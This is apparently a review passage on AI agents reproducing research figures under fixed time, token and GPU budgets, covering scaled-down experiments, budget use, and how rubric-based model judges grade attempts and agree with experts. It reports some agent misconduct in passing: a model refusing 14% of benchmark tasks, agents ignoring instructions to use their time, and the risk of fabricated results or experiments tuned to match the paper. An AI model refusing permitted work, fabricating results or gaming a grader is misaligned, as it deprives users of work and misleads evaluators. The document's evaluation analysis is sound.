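The agent can't easily measure how quickly the effect grows. Training both methods once for 1.5 minutes and once for 3.75 would use 10.5 minutes, almost a quarter of the training time, and each comparison would have a standard error of 1.4 points, too large to tell a 1-point effect from a 2-point one. The pilot can still show that neither method has learned anything after 1.5 minutes, which would be enough to reject the short runs. Otherwise, the agent has to rely on what it knows about similar experiments and on any training curves elsewhere in the paper.

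### Effects that depend on scale

Some effects are absent in small models. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) teaches language models to call outside tools such as a calculator. Falck and colleagues summarise one of its figures as showing that models with more than 1 billion parameters learn to use these tools well. An agent that shrank the model to 100 million parameters would probably find no benefit, but that result would not be evidence against the claim.

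In this case the agent can keep the large model, because the method starts from a trained model that anyone can download. It can save time by using fewer training examples and test questions. The smallest version that still tests the claim has one model below the threshold and one above it.

There is no such shortcut if the large model has to be trained from scratch. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that language models score no better than chance on some benchmarks until they are trained with a lot of compute, so a small run may produce two flat lines whether or not the claim is true.

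The threshold can be less sharp than a published figure suggests. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. At slightly larger sizes, some seeds learned the skill well and others failed almost completely. It took still larger models for most seeds to succeed. The researchers found a similar split when they partly reset a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times and trained it on multiple-choice questions after each reset. The split disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters.

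Cutting seeds is especially risky for a skill like this. If 20% of small runs learn it, three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the agent would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The standard errors in the worked example also help little here, because the average of a few successes and many failures describes neither group. If the model is below the minimum size, no number of seeds will help, and after three failures the agent cannot tell whether it ran too few seeds or used too small a model.

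Shortening training carries a similar risk. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some skills also appear suddenly and at unpredictable moments during training, so a short run may end before they appear.

Other effects are larger in small models. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An agent working at the smaller size could reproduce the direction of the result but greatly overstate its magnitude.

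An obvious response is to measure the effect at several small sizes and extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues tried this on an old question about the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They asked whether its normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network in a stable range, should come before or after the main computation in each block. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with 1,535 runs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, so the whole study used only about as much as four or five runs at a billion parameters, which is modest by industry standards.

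Even so, the extrapolation did not settle the question. "Before" was better across the sizes they tested, but the forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about the lowest error each design could reach. If the two designs shared a limit, "before" stayed ahead, but if each had its own, "after" eventually overtook it. They chose "before" because of its measured results and because it was easier to tune.

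Extrapolation can also fail over much smaller increases in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training data. Extrapolating from models with about 35 and 50 million parameters predicted that 24 repetitions would be best at 80 million, but the best value among those tested was 8. Lourie and colleagues recommend their approach only for changes to the model, because the link between training error and useful skills no longer holds when the data changes.

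Replica's one-hour budget rules out a study like theirs anyway. They describe their smallest models as training "in under an hour on a single GPU", so an agent couldn't complete hundreds of runs. Reproducing a figure doesn't require a forecast, so the agent can report what it found at the size it tested, provided it makes clear that the original claim concerns a larger one. A positive result shows that the claim holds at the smaller size, but a negative result is harder to interpret because the claim could be false or the cause could be the scale, poor tuning or a bug.

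### Claims about parallel hardware

The hardware is part of any experiment that tests a claim about speed. HOGWILD!, a 2011 method by Recht and colleagues, lets several processor cores update the same model at once without waiting for one another. One claim in Replica is that this solves a standard prediction problem much faster. The agent can use a smaller problem and fewer repeats, but it needs several real cores. If it has four, it can measure the speed-up on one to four cores and should end the curve there.

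An agent reproducing a parallel speed-up can't shrink the problem too far, because starting and coordinating the cores would eventually take more time than they save. The programming language can also hide the speed-up. In standard Python, threads in one process mostly take turns, so an agent that used them for the calculation could find no speed-up and wrongly blame the method.

Which substitutions preserve a claim depends on the quantity being measured. In a 2016 paper, Mnih and colleagues trained game-playing agents with many parallel workers, and Replica includes two of the paper's figures. One supports the claim that training takes less clock time as the number of workers grows, which can only be tested on real parallel hardware. The other supports a claim about data efficiency, that some of the methods learn more from the same amount of experience when they have more workers. In principle,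 an AI agent could test this second claim on one core by running the workers in turn, as long as it reproduced the delays between their updates.

### Experiments that need a frontier model

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models available, is far beyond any budget discussed here. But many papers only use such a model, and Replica's agents have access to several commercial ones. The number of calls the agent can make within the hour then limits the experiment.

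*The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that writes research papers and scores them with an automated reviewer. One figure shows how the scores vary across three research fields and four underlying models, which makes 12 combinations. To shrink the experiment, an agent could generate fewer papers for each combination or cover one field instead of three. It should keep at least two of the models so it can compare them, though with only two it is testing a narrower claim. If one of the original models is no longer available, the agent can use a successor to test whether scores still vary between models, but not whether the original numbers were right.

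The rewritten Codex instructions include a fallback for experiments like this. If the full pipeline takes too much compute, the agent should run the smallest real piece of it, such as one model in one setting, and label everything else as a stand-in. This is much better than inventing all 12 results, and it can show that the pipeline works. But it is not a faithful scale-down by the definition above, because one model in one field leaves nothing to compare.

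### When the claim cannot be tested

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the budget is too small to test the claim. One reason is that the agent lacks something essential, such as parallel cores or a model above the threshold. Another is that the effect is too small to detect. In the worked example, suppose the true difference were 0.5 points instead of 2. To make it two standard errors at a single model size, the agent would need

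n = 2 × (2 / 0.5)² = 32 seeds per method

or 64 runs in 45 minutes, which allows 42 seconds each. If the effect takes 3.75 minutes of training to appear, the agent can afford only 12 runs, six per method, and the difference would be about 0.9 standard errors. Whatever those runs showed, they would say very little about the claim.

An agent can do this calculation before it starts if the paper reports the size of the effect and the variation between seeds. If the paper doesn't report the variation, a few quick runs of one method with different seeds give a rough estimate. The agent can test any plan by asking what it would conclude if the two curves came out identical. If it would blame the small scale for any disagreement with the paper, the experiment can't count against the claim, and agreement is only weak support for it.

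Replica gives agents little room to stop at that conclusion, because they have to submit a plot and a write-up and lose credit if either is missing. The most useful submission is probably a real partial experiment, with a write-up that explains which part of the claim it could not test and what budget would be enough. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection of tasks would need agents that test thoroughly and report honestly when a result does not replicate. Such agents would also have to distinguish a failed replication from an experiment that was too small to test the claim.

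## How agents spend the time, tokens and money they are given

An agent that reproduces a figure has two budgets. The inference budget covers the model's reading and writing as it plans, programs and interprets results, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens or dollars. The experiment budget covers the GPU time and wall-clock time used to run the experiments.

Writing tokens and running jobs on the GPU count against the same time limit. In the harness that Falck and colleagues built for Faraday, a single turn can be up to 16,000 tokens long. A model that writes 80 tokens a second (an assumed speed) would take 200 seconds to write that much, or more than 5% of the hour, and the GPU would be idle unless a run was already under way. The harness therefore lets Faraday start a long job in the background, continue with other work, and return to the job when it finishes.

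An agent can also run out of tokens before its hour is up, because the harness never shortens its record of the conversation. A limit of 128,000 tokens was enough for one-hour tasks. For a test with longer experiments, Falck and colleagues doubled the limit and estimated that the agent could then work for about eight hours.

Every agent tested on Replica had one hour and the same share of a GPU, but agents could use different amounts of inference in that time. A single score does not separate the effect of inference from that of time and hardware. Faraday's attempts include tokens used by its planner as well as by Codex, so its results can be compared fairly with those of other agents at equal time and hardware, but not necessarily at equal cost.

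### How an agent learns what remains

A language model cannot reliably track how much time has passed, so it needs a tool to check. In Replica, the agent can run a script called check_time.sh to see how much of the hour is left, but it is not required to.

Faraday also has to keep track of its coding agent, Codex. One command shows how many output tokens Codex may still write. Faraday can set a deadline for each request, and if Codex misses it, Faraday receives a partial record of the work. Codex doesn't receive the task prompt, so it learns of the one-hour limit only if Faraday passes it on. Faraday's instructions recommend many small requests, because cancelling a single large one wastes most of the work Codex has done on it.

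The task prompt encourages agents to use the full hour for extra seeds, checks and improvements, but discourages busywork. Agents may finish early if they run out of productive ideas, so they have to judge whether another run is worthwhile.

### Unused time in Replica

The main evidence that agents stop too early comes from the rewritten instructions for Codex, which Falck and colleagues produced in 24 rounds. In each round, Codex attempted ten training tasks eight times each, for a total of 1,920 attempts across all rounds. After each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked through all the attempts so far and the judge's comments on them, then revised the instructions. The final version describes using the full budget as the "most-ignored rule" and states that agents submit "with 40+ min unused".

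This is a model's summary of the attempts rather than a measured average, and it doesn't include the number that ended early or identify the tasks. Claude was looking for ways to raise the score, so it had more reason to mention early stops that lost credit than ones that did no harm. Still, the wording suggests that earlier versions already included an instruction to use the time and that Codex often didn't follow it.

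The final instructions tell Codex not to submit while more than about five minutes remain. It should use spare time first to run any real part of the experiment it skipped, then to add missing conditions, then to run more seeds. Each write-up must state how many minutes the agent used, as shown by the timer. These instructions did not meaningfully raise Codex's average score.

Leaving 40 minutes unused can seriously harm an agent's result or make no difference. In the worked budget above, the agent needed 15 minutes for reading, programming and plotting. If it had stopped after 20 minutes, it would have had 5 minutes for training. That is enough for only one run of 3.75 minutes, so it could not have compared the two methods.

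The boosting example is different because the full experiment runs quickly. Its rubric gives full marks for effort to an agent that gets a clean result at the first attempt, checks that the ten curves are similar, and stops. The rubric for another task, on how language models learn facts, scores effort by whether the agent kept working towards a valid comparison, "not by wall-clock consumed". The five-minute rule would make an agent on the boosting task continue for most of an hour with little to gain. Low average time use alone would therefore not show that agents allocate time badly.

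### More turns do not identify the better agent

*PaperBenchX* gives measured averages for much longer tasks. A turn here is one step of the agent's interaction with its tools. The table shows seven of the ten combinations of model and harness, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and Tencent's HY3.

| Model | Harness | Average turns | Average hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 348.7 | 5.96 | 59.08% |
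| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 113.0 | 4.65 | 58.17% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 112.0 | 5.09 | 57.96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 237.8 | 3.28 | 55.07% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 259.2 | 6.52 | 52.52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 372.6 | 6.74 | 45.47% |
| HY3 | Claude Code | 197.4 | 4.94 | 27.53% |

Across all ten combinations, the correlation with score was −0.14 for turns and about −0.2 for hours. With only ten points, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.63 to be distinguishable from zero, so these results show no clear relationship and are not evidence that long attempts lower scores.

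They also can't show what would happen if one model had more turns. A weak model may take many turns because it keeps repairing its own mistakes, and it might do even worse if the evaluator cut it off. Codex and Claude Code also divide work into turns differently, so the fairest comparisons are within one harness. In Claude Code, Fable 5 scored about 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with less than a third of the turns. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Opus 5 took over the 14% of tasks that Fable 5 refused.

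A long attempt can gain little over a shorter one. On one antenna task, Fable 5 scored 28.9% in 159 turns, while GPT-6 Astra scored 27.4% in 464 and HY3 scored 18.1% in 390. Fable 5 completed three versions of the antenna and recovered several of the required measurements.

*PaperBenchX* used fixed rules to sort the time spent on tools, in 50 attempts by each of four models, into five activities: reconstructing the paper's experiment, writing the implementation, running the scientific software, diagnosing and tuning, and preparing and rerunning the evidence. Running the software took between 51.8% and 63.3% of that time, depending on the model. Fable 5 spent 37.1% on reconstruction and implementation, the largest share of the four models.

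Fable 5 therefore had at most 11.1% left for diagnosis, tuning and evidence. This is a small share, given that agents lost the most credit when showing that their results supported the claim. But Fable 5 still scored close to the best agent, so a careful start may have left it with less to diagnose than other agents. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of early decisions may explain both the number of turns and the final score.

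A result from Faraday's training fits this explanation. Faraday learned by attempting tasks with the rubric judge's scores as its reward, which made the choices that led to high scores more likely. In the later stages of training, the judge also divided the credit for each attempt among its turns. It gave the most weight to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, and extra weight to turns in which Faraday handed work to Codex. The data cover 577,585 turns, or roughly 50 per attempt. However, the weights are a model's estimates of what mattered, and nobody tested them by changing an early decision and rerunning the rest of the attempt.

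### Higher spending in OmniQ

Du and colleagues recorded the model inference cost of each attempt. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, Kimi Code with K3 and several Codex combinations cost more than Claude Code with Opus 5.5, the most successful system, but succeeded less often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its developer's harness cost the least and beat several systems that cost at least ten times as much.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded on about 85% of tasks, but Opus 5 cost $16 per task while GPT-5.6 Sol, run through OpenAI's API, cost $35. That works out to about $19 and $41 per successful reproduction.

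Du and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as "thinking more but doing less", meaning that expensive agents often reasoned more without running more of the experiment. Cost alone cannot establish this, because a high bill can also come from a high price per token or from a long record that the model has to reread at every step. Testing the explanation would require measuring how many reasoning tokens each agent used, and the number and size of the experiments it ran.

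Their own system, Residual Agents (RA), gives more direct evidence about useful spending. It runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in three roles: a planner divides up the work, executors carry it out, and a critic compares each intermediate result with the paper. If the critic rejects a result, RA repairs the step or changes the plan. With the same model and 24-hour limit, RA raised the success rate from 68% to about 85%, at $5.60 per task.

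The critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results, and 90% of the successful tasks needed at least one correction, including all 13 that RA completed and the ordinary harness did not. RA's net gain was about ten tasks, so it must have failed on roughly three that the ordinary harness completed.

RA's extra spending on checks probably helped, but Du and colleagues had also developed RA on the five hardest tasks, and it kept expert-approved lessons from its failures on them. The comparison does not separate the effect of these lessons from that of the critic. The critic could also check work against the published result, which agents in Replica never see.

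### What happens when one model gets more tokens

The comparisons between models don't show how much a given model would gain from a larger inference budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions.

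The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, with or without feedback. With feedback, it learned whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, received a partial score. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary so the attempt could continue.

The table shows the average gain when the budget is raised from the largest that evaluators typically use to the largest in the study. The benchmarks cover difficult mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) and medicine (HealthBench).

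| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Combined gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.9 points | 11.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 15.5 points | 8.3 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.2 points | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
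| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. This makes a large difference for TerminalBench, where the raw gain is small but the budget grew by a factor of only 1.4 and all six models were still improving at the limit. Its adjusted gain of 9 points is rough because it extrapolates from such a small increase.

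Extra tokens can help an agent even without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models improved without it, though feedback nearly doubled the gain. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference, perhaps because the models could run code to test their own answers, whereas they had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. Self-checking doesn't explain everything, since models also had tools on SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget barely helped with or without feedback. On HealthBench, scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens even when the model received a score for every answer.

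Feedback had a clearer effect on repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25.2 points from the first answer to the last with feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. The corresponding gains on SWE-Bench Pro were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Most of the SWE-Bench Pro gain came within three or four answers, which helps explain why more tokens added so little after that.

The scoring overstates how useful the gains without feedback would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in an attempt was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but extra tokens had the same pattern of effects. An agent in Replica has to settle on one figure, so it benefits from a second version only if it can tell which is better.

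A score at one fixed budget can understate ability. On FrontierMath, the same models scored about 12 points higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. The two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a small budget can also hide part of the difference between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models over the same range.

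A larger budget can also go to several independent attempts. This worked best on the two benchmarks without tools and worst on those where the agent builds up files and results as it works. Figure reproduction is closer to the second kind, so one longer attempt is probably a better use of tokens than several short ones. But none of the benchmarks in this study limits the agent to an hour on part of a GPU. In Replica, extra tokens may help an agent choose a better experiment, but generating them leaves less time to run it.

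### Measuring allocation itself

A benchmark would have to record more than a final score and a total cost to show whether agents allocate their budgets well. The *PaperBenchX* time analysis is a good start, but it covers only the time spent on tools. A fuller record would give the tokens and minutes spent on reasoning, programming, running experiments, checking and writing, and the share of time the GPU was working. Evaluators could then see whether the extra money spent on an expensive attempt went to reasoning or to experiments.

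They would also need results at several budgets. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared people and agents on machine-learning research tasks at several time limits. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had 2 hours, but people gained more from extra time and scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours in total. Those agents are now old, but the comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on the time limit.

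For figure reproduction, a benchmark could measure the effect of time in two ways. One is to score the work that an agent has completed after b minutes of a one-hour attempt. The other is to start a new attempt and tell the agent that it has only b minutes. If C(b) is the average score from the first method and A(b) the average from the second, then

A(b) − C(b)

shows how much the agent gains by knowing about the shorter limit in advance. Suppose an agent with an hour begins a 40-minute run and has no figure after 30 minutes. C(30) would be close to zero, even though its plan may be sensible. If it chose a smaller experiment when told that it had 30 minutes, A(30) would be much higher. An agent that ignored its budget would get about the same score either way.

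The first method needs little extra computing, because agents in Replica have to save each version of their figure. Falck and colleagues used the judge to score Faraday's successive figures on nine held-out tasks and plotted the scores against time. They chose the strongest of eight attempts for each task, so the plots show that Faraday can improve its work within the hour but not how much an average attempt improves.

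The value of the last hour of a long attempt is C(T) − C(T − 1), where T is the full length in hours. For Replica, measuring the last ten minutes would be more useful. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar measure for tokens. They treat a curve as nearly flat if growth at the token limit is below 1 point per tenfold increase, or less than about 0.3 points for the final doubling. Their curves can't fall because each point uses the best answer so far. C(b) should use the latest figure instead, because a reproduction can get worse if an agent replaces a sound result with a poor one.

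When an agent stops early, the evaluator could save and score its attempt, then ask it to continue for the remaining time. Stopping was reasonable if the score hardly changes, while a substantial rise would show that the agent misjudged the value of another run. This would test the complaint about 40 unused minutes much better than an average finishing time would.

Testing an agent at several budgets would be affordable for short tasks. Replica already has a one-hour budget. Running its 68 held-out tasks eight times each at 15 minutes and eight times each at 30 minutes would add 408 hours on a one-seventh share of an H200, or about 58 hours on a full GPU. The models and the judge would add to the cost. PaperBenchX would be much more expensive to repeat because its agents spend an average of 5.55 hours on each task.

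## How a reproduced figure is graded

A faithful reproduction at a smaller scale often should not match the published figure. Wen and colleagues found larger optimizer speed-ups in small models, so an agent that tests their large-model speed-up of 1.1 on a small model should get about 1.4. Grading by resemblance alone would favor a plot showing exactly 1.1, even though that result would probably mean that the code had a bug or that the agent had adjusted the experiment until it matched the paper.

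### Tolerances, verdicts and rubrics

An evaluator could instead compare numbers and accept any result within a set margin. This works well for experiments that run at full size. Friedman and colleagues report an error rate of 0.054 for boosting with stumps, so an evaluator could accept anything from 0.044 to 0.064. The check takes little effort and always gives the same result the same grade. For a scaled-down experiment, though, nobody knows the right number in advance, and a margin wide enough to accept every reasonable scale-down would also accept many wrong results.

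Checking a number against a margin also doesn't show how the agent got it. *PaperBenchX* addresses this with its clean rerun, and it hides the margins, so the agent never learns how close its number has to be.

Another option is to judge whether the claim held up, as *RECLAIM* does by giving each claim a single whole-number score. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and 6 or 7 as a partial one. A breach of integrity disqualifies the attempt and scores 0. The other low scores distinguish kinds of failure. An agent gets 3 if it was running the right experiment but lost its resources before it had a valid number, and reported this honestly. It gets 4 for a weak attempt, such as using its own version of the method without checking it against a reference.

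For scaled-down experiments, a verdict on the claim works better than a numeric margin, because a claim like "the first method learns faster" can be true at any size. But many figures support more than one claim. The LSTM figure in the scale-down examples is meant to show that peephole connections help and that they help more at long intervals. An agent might show the first and not the second, and a reader could not tell from a single number which claim had been reproduced.

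A rubric splits the grade into separate criteria. *SA-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's code on four kinds of departure from the paper: numerical precision, the method and its formulas, the experimental protocol, and the order of steps. In one example, the paper trained its model in two phases and the agent merged them into one. The judge gave 0.25 for step order because nobody could check the first phase separately. The judge must cite the file and line behind each score so that readers can check it.

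PaperBenchX combines these approaches. Ordinary code checks units, file formats and numerical margins, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the models under test, scores the criteria that need scientific interpretation.

### How Replica's judge works

Agents can shrink Replica's experiments in ways that nobody can list beforehand. Falck and colleagues therefore use a rubric for each figure, and a model writes it:

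1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric from a short, general prompt. It does not see the gold plot, so that the rubric describes the paper's claim instead of the exact values and axis ranges.
2. The agent attempts the task without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, receives the rubric and the gold plot, along with the agent's code, its saved versions and the full transcript. It has ten minutes and the same computing resources as the agent, and it can rerun the code.
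4. The judge gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions.
5. The average of the five scores is the grade for the attempt.

A reproduced figure is graded on its visual match with the published figure, its support for the scientific claim, the faithfulness of the implementation, the use of the compute budget, and scientific integrity. Integrity covers following the instructions and not cheating.

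Ten minutes is not enough to repeat a training run that took most of an hour, so for long experiments the judge can only read the code and logs and rerun small parts.

### The rubric for one figure

One of the sample rubrics that Falck and colleagues published is for Figure 4 of *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002). The paper's main result is that an LSTM with peepholes can learn to distinguish spikes 50 time steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart, without any short examples to learn from. In Figure 4, the horizontal axis is the minimum interval between spikes, and the vertical axis is the average number of training streams (long sequences of spikes) a network needs to learn to measure the intervals.

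The rubric describes what an attempt at each level might look like. The judge can also give scores in between.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | Unrelated axes, or a single unlabelled line | Correct axes, but a curve for only one of the two networks | Correct axes, with a labelled curve for each network |
| Claim reproduction | Invented curves, or a result that contradicts the claim without comment | A gap at only one interval, or curves too noisy to separate, with the limitation stated | Far fewer streams with peepholes at several intervals, or a different result caused by the smaller scale, with a clear caveat |
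| Implementation fidelity | Only one network, or a different task | The right task, but faulty peepholes, such as none on one of the three gates | Both networks built as described and tested at several intervals, with a sensible test for when each has learned the task |
| Experimental effort | Stopping early with an obviously broken result | No example | Fixing a problem after the first run, then testing more intervals with several seeds |

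An attempt can score 1 for claim reproduction without reproducing the claim, if the smaller scale changed the result and the attempt makes a fair comparison with a clear caveat. This protects an agent that reports an honest negative result, which a simple pass-or-fail grade would not do.

Hiding the gold plot can also lead to errors in the rubric. Claude inferred that Figure 4 had two curves because the paper compares two networks, including in other figures. If the published figure had only one curve, an agent that matched it exactly would get about 0.5 for visual fidelity. The judge has access to the gold plot and might detect the mismatch, but Falck and colleagues do not explain what it should do when the plot and the rubric disagree.

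The compute dimension also changes between the description and the rubrics. Falck and colleagues define it as good use of the compute budget, but its name in all three sample rubrics is "experimental effort". In the Gers rubric, evidence of effort includes fixing a bug and rerunning, or adding intervals once a small run has worked. Another rubric gives no weight to the time used. An agent that wasted half its hour and then debugged hard could do well, so the score is poor evidence of how well an agent divides its time.

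None of the three sample rubrics has a section on integrity, so they don't show how the judge decides that score.

### What the average conceals

Suppose that an attempt gets these scores:

| Visual fidelity | Claim reproduction | Implementation fidelity | Compute or effort | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Its grade is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.76, which is fairly high for a figure that may be no evidence for the claim. The 0.4 for implementation could mean that the agent used the same standard LSTM for both curves and changed only a setting, in which case peepholes would not explain any gap between the curves.

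A second attempt has a sound implementation (0.9) but a noisier figure that only partly supports the claim. It scores 0.6 for visual fidelity, 0.5 for the claim, 0.7 for effort and 1.0 for integrity, which gives it a grade of 0.74. Most researchers would trust it more than the first attempt, but it ranks lower.

Each dimension can change the grade by at most 0.2. Even if the first attempt had scored zero for implementation, its grade would have been 0.68. A careful judge that found the fault in the code might lower the grade further by reducing the claim score too, but the averaging does not require this.

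Integrity works the same way. Faraday's instructions include a warning that fabricated results "will score 0". A zero for integrity alone would still leave a grade of up to 0.8, so the judge would have to give zeros on every dimension to bring the grade to 0. In RECLAIM, a breach of integrity sets the whole score to zero.

The geometric mean would penalize serious failures more heavily. It multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so a zero on any dimension makes the grade zero. For the first attempt it gives 0.73, only slightly below the ordinary average. It would therefore catch a missing implementation but not a mediocre one. Publishing the five scores separately would be more useful than either average, and Falck and colleagues do this for the training tasks.

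### Whether experts agree with the judge

Falck and colleagues tested the judge against 19 human experts who had finished or were working on a PhD. For each task, an expert ranked six attempts at the same figure from best to worst, without knowing the source of each. Four attempts came from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Claude and one from Codex. The experts could see the code, transcripts and plots. Their instructions were to trust their own judgment and not to require the formatting to match. They produced 76 rankings across ten tasks.

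A simpler baseline judge used the same model but had one fixed prompt for every task, similar to the experts' instructions.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Six attempts form 15 pairs. If two rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

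| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order | Out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% | 12.5 |
| Two runs of the baseline judge | 0.46 | 73% | 11.0 |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% | 8.9 |
| Baseline judge and an expert | 0.15 | 58% | 8.6 |

The rubric judge agreed with an expert on only about 9 of the 15 pairs in a ranking, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. The baseline judge agreed on about a third of a pair fewer per ranking.

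A second analysis looked only at disputed pairs, meaning pairs that the two judges ranked in opposite orders with a gap of more than 0.02 in both sets of scores. Experts sided with the rubric judge on 63% of them (p = 0.109). If experts had no preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The analysis accounted for pairs from the same task being related. With only ten tasks, adding tasks would have helped more than adding experts per task.

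These are weak results for a judge that, according to a section heading in the paper, "reliably captures human taste". The abstract also claims that the judge agrees with human assessment. The body text is more cautiously worded and mentions several tasks on which the judge and the experts disagreed.

The best defence of the judge is that Falck and colleagues chose difficult tasks. They began with 131 that a general machine-learning expert could assess, kept those with widely spread scores under both judges, and then took the ones on which the judges disagreed most. This selection itself lowers the correlations with experts. When the judges rank a pair of attempts in opposite orders, an expert has to agree with one judge and disagree with the other, so the judges' average contribution to τ from that pair is zero. On ordinary tasks, both judges would probably agree with experts more often.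 Experts also agreed with the judge more often in a separate study of attempts where it had scored Faraday clearly ahead.

This defence explains the low values better than it explains the small difference between the judges. A better judge should have a clear lead on tasks with many disputes, but the rubric judge was only 0.04 ahead. Agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher, but measuring it would require a random sample of tasks.

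The experts' own disagreement is a weaker excuse than it seems. It is tempting to treat 0.30 as the most that any judge could achieve, but a good judge could do better. Suppose that there is a shared expert opinion about every pair, and that each expert independently follows it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.65

which gives p ≈ 0.77. A judge that always followed the shared opinion would agree with an individual expert on 77% of pairs, for a τ of about 0.55. On the same assumptions, the rubric judge follows the shared opinion on about 67% of pairs and the baseline judge on about 64%. The model is crude, since some pairs are harder than others and experts may simply value different things. If they do, there is no single human taste for a judge to capture.

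### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

The rubric judge's clearest advantage is consistency. Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight attempts from late in Faraday's training, each group on a single task, and had each judge score every attempt eight times. They measured how much of the score variation within a group was noise, meaning variation between repeated scores of the same attempt.

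Let S be the variance between the attempts' long-run average scores, and N the variance between repeated scores of one attempt. Averaging m scores divides the noise by m, so its share of the total is

(N/m) / (S + N/m)

Three samples from the rubric judge had about the same noise share as eight from the baseline judge, so the ratio N/S was about 2.7 (8/3) times as large for the baseline judge. Each sample takes up to ten minutes, so judging an attempt takes at most 30 minutes with three samples and up to 80 with eight. This saving is considerable when the judge's score is also the training reward.

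S measures how much the judge's average scores differ for any reason, whether or not the attempts differ in quality. A program that graded attempts by the length of the write-up would have no noise, but its grades would be nearly useless. Any mistake in a rubric, such as a wrong guess about the number of curves, affects every sample in the same way, so averaging cannot remove it. The mistake can even make the judge look more precise by consistently separating attempts on a point that doesn't matter.

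Consistent errors of this kind do occur. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores with answers that could be checked directly. After the researchers accounted for the task and the agent's performance on the checkable part, rubric scores still differed by model, from 26.8 points below expectation to 11.6 points above. The researchers suggest that the rubric scores partly reflect the style of the work or the model family. Some of the difference could be real quality that the checkable answers did not measure.

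In Replica, GPT-5.5 is the judge, one of the agents under test, and the model behind Faraday's coding tool. There is no direct evidence that it favours its own work. Having a model from another company regrade the same attempts could test this.

Automatic judges seem to be less reliable when the agent has more freedom. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert scores on 40 attempts, each scored from 1 to 5 by an author of the original study. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.83 when the agent only had to interpret material supplied to it, but 0.59 when it had to reproduce the result from the paper alone. In the second case, the automatic scores were also 0.6 points lower than the experts'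 on average. Each group had only 12 to 15 attempts. Kappa values are not comparable with the values of τ above.

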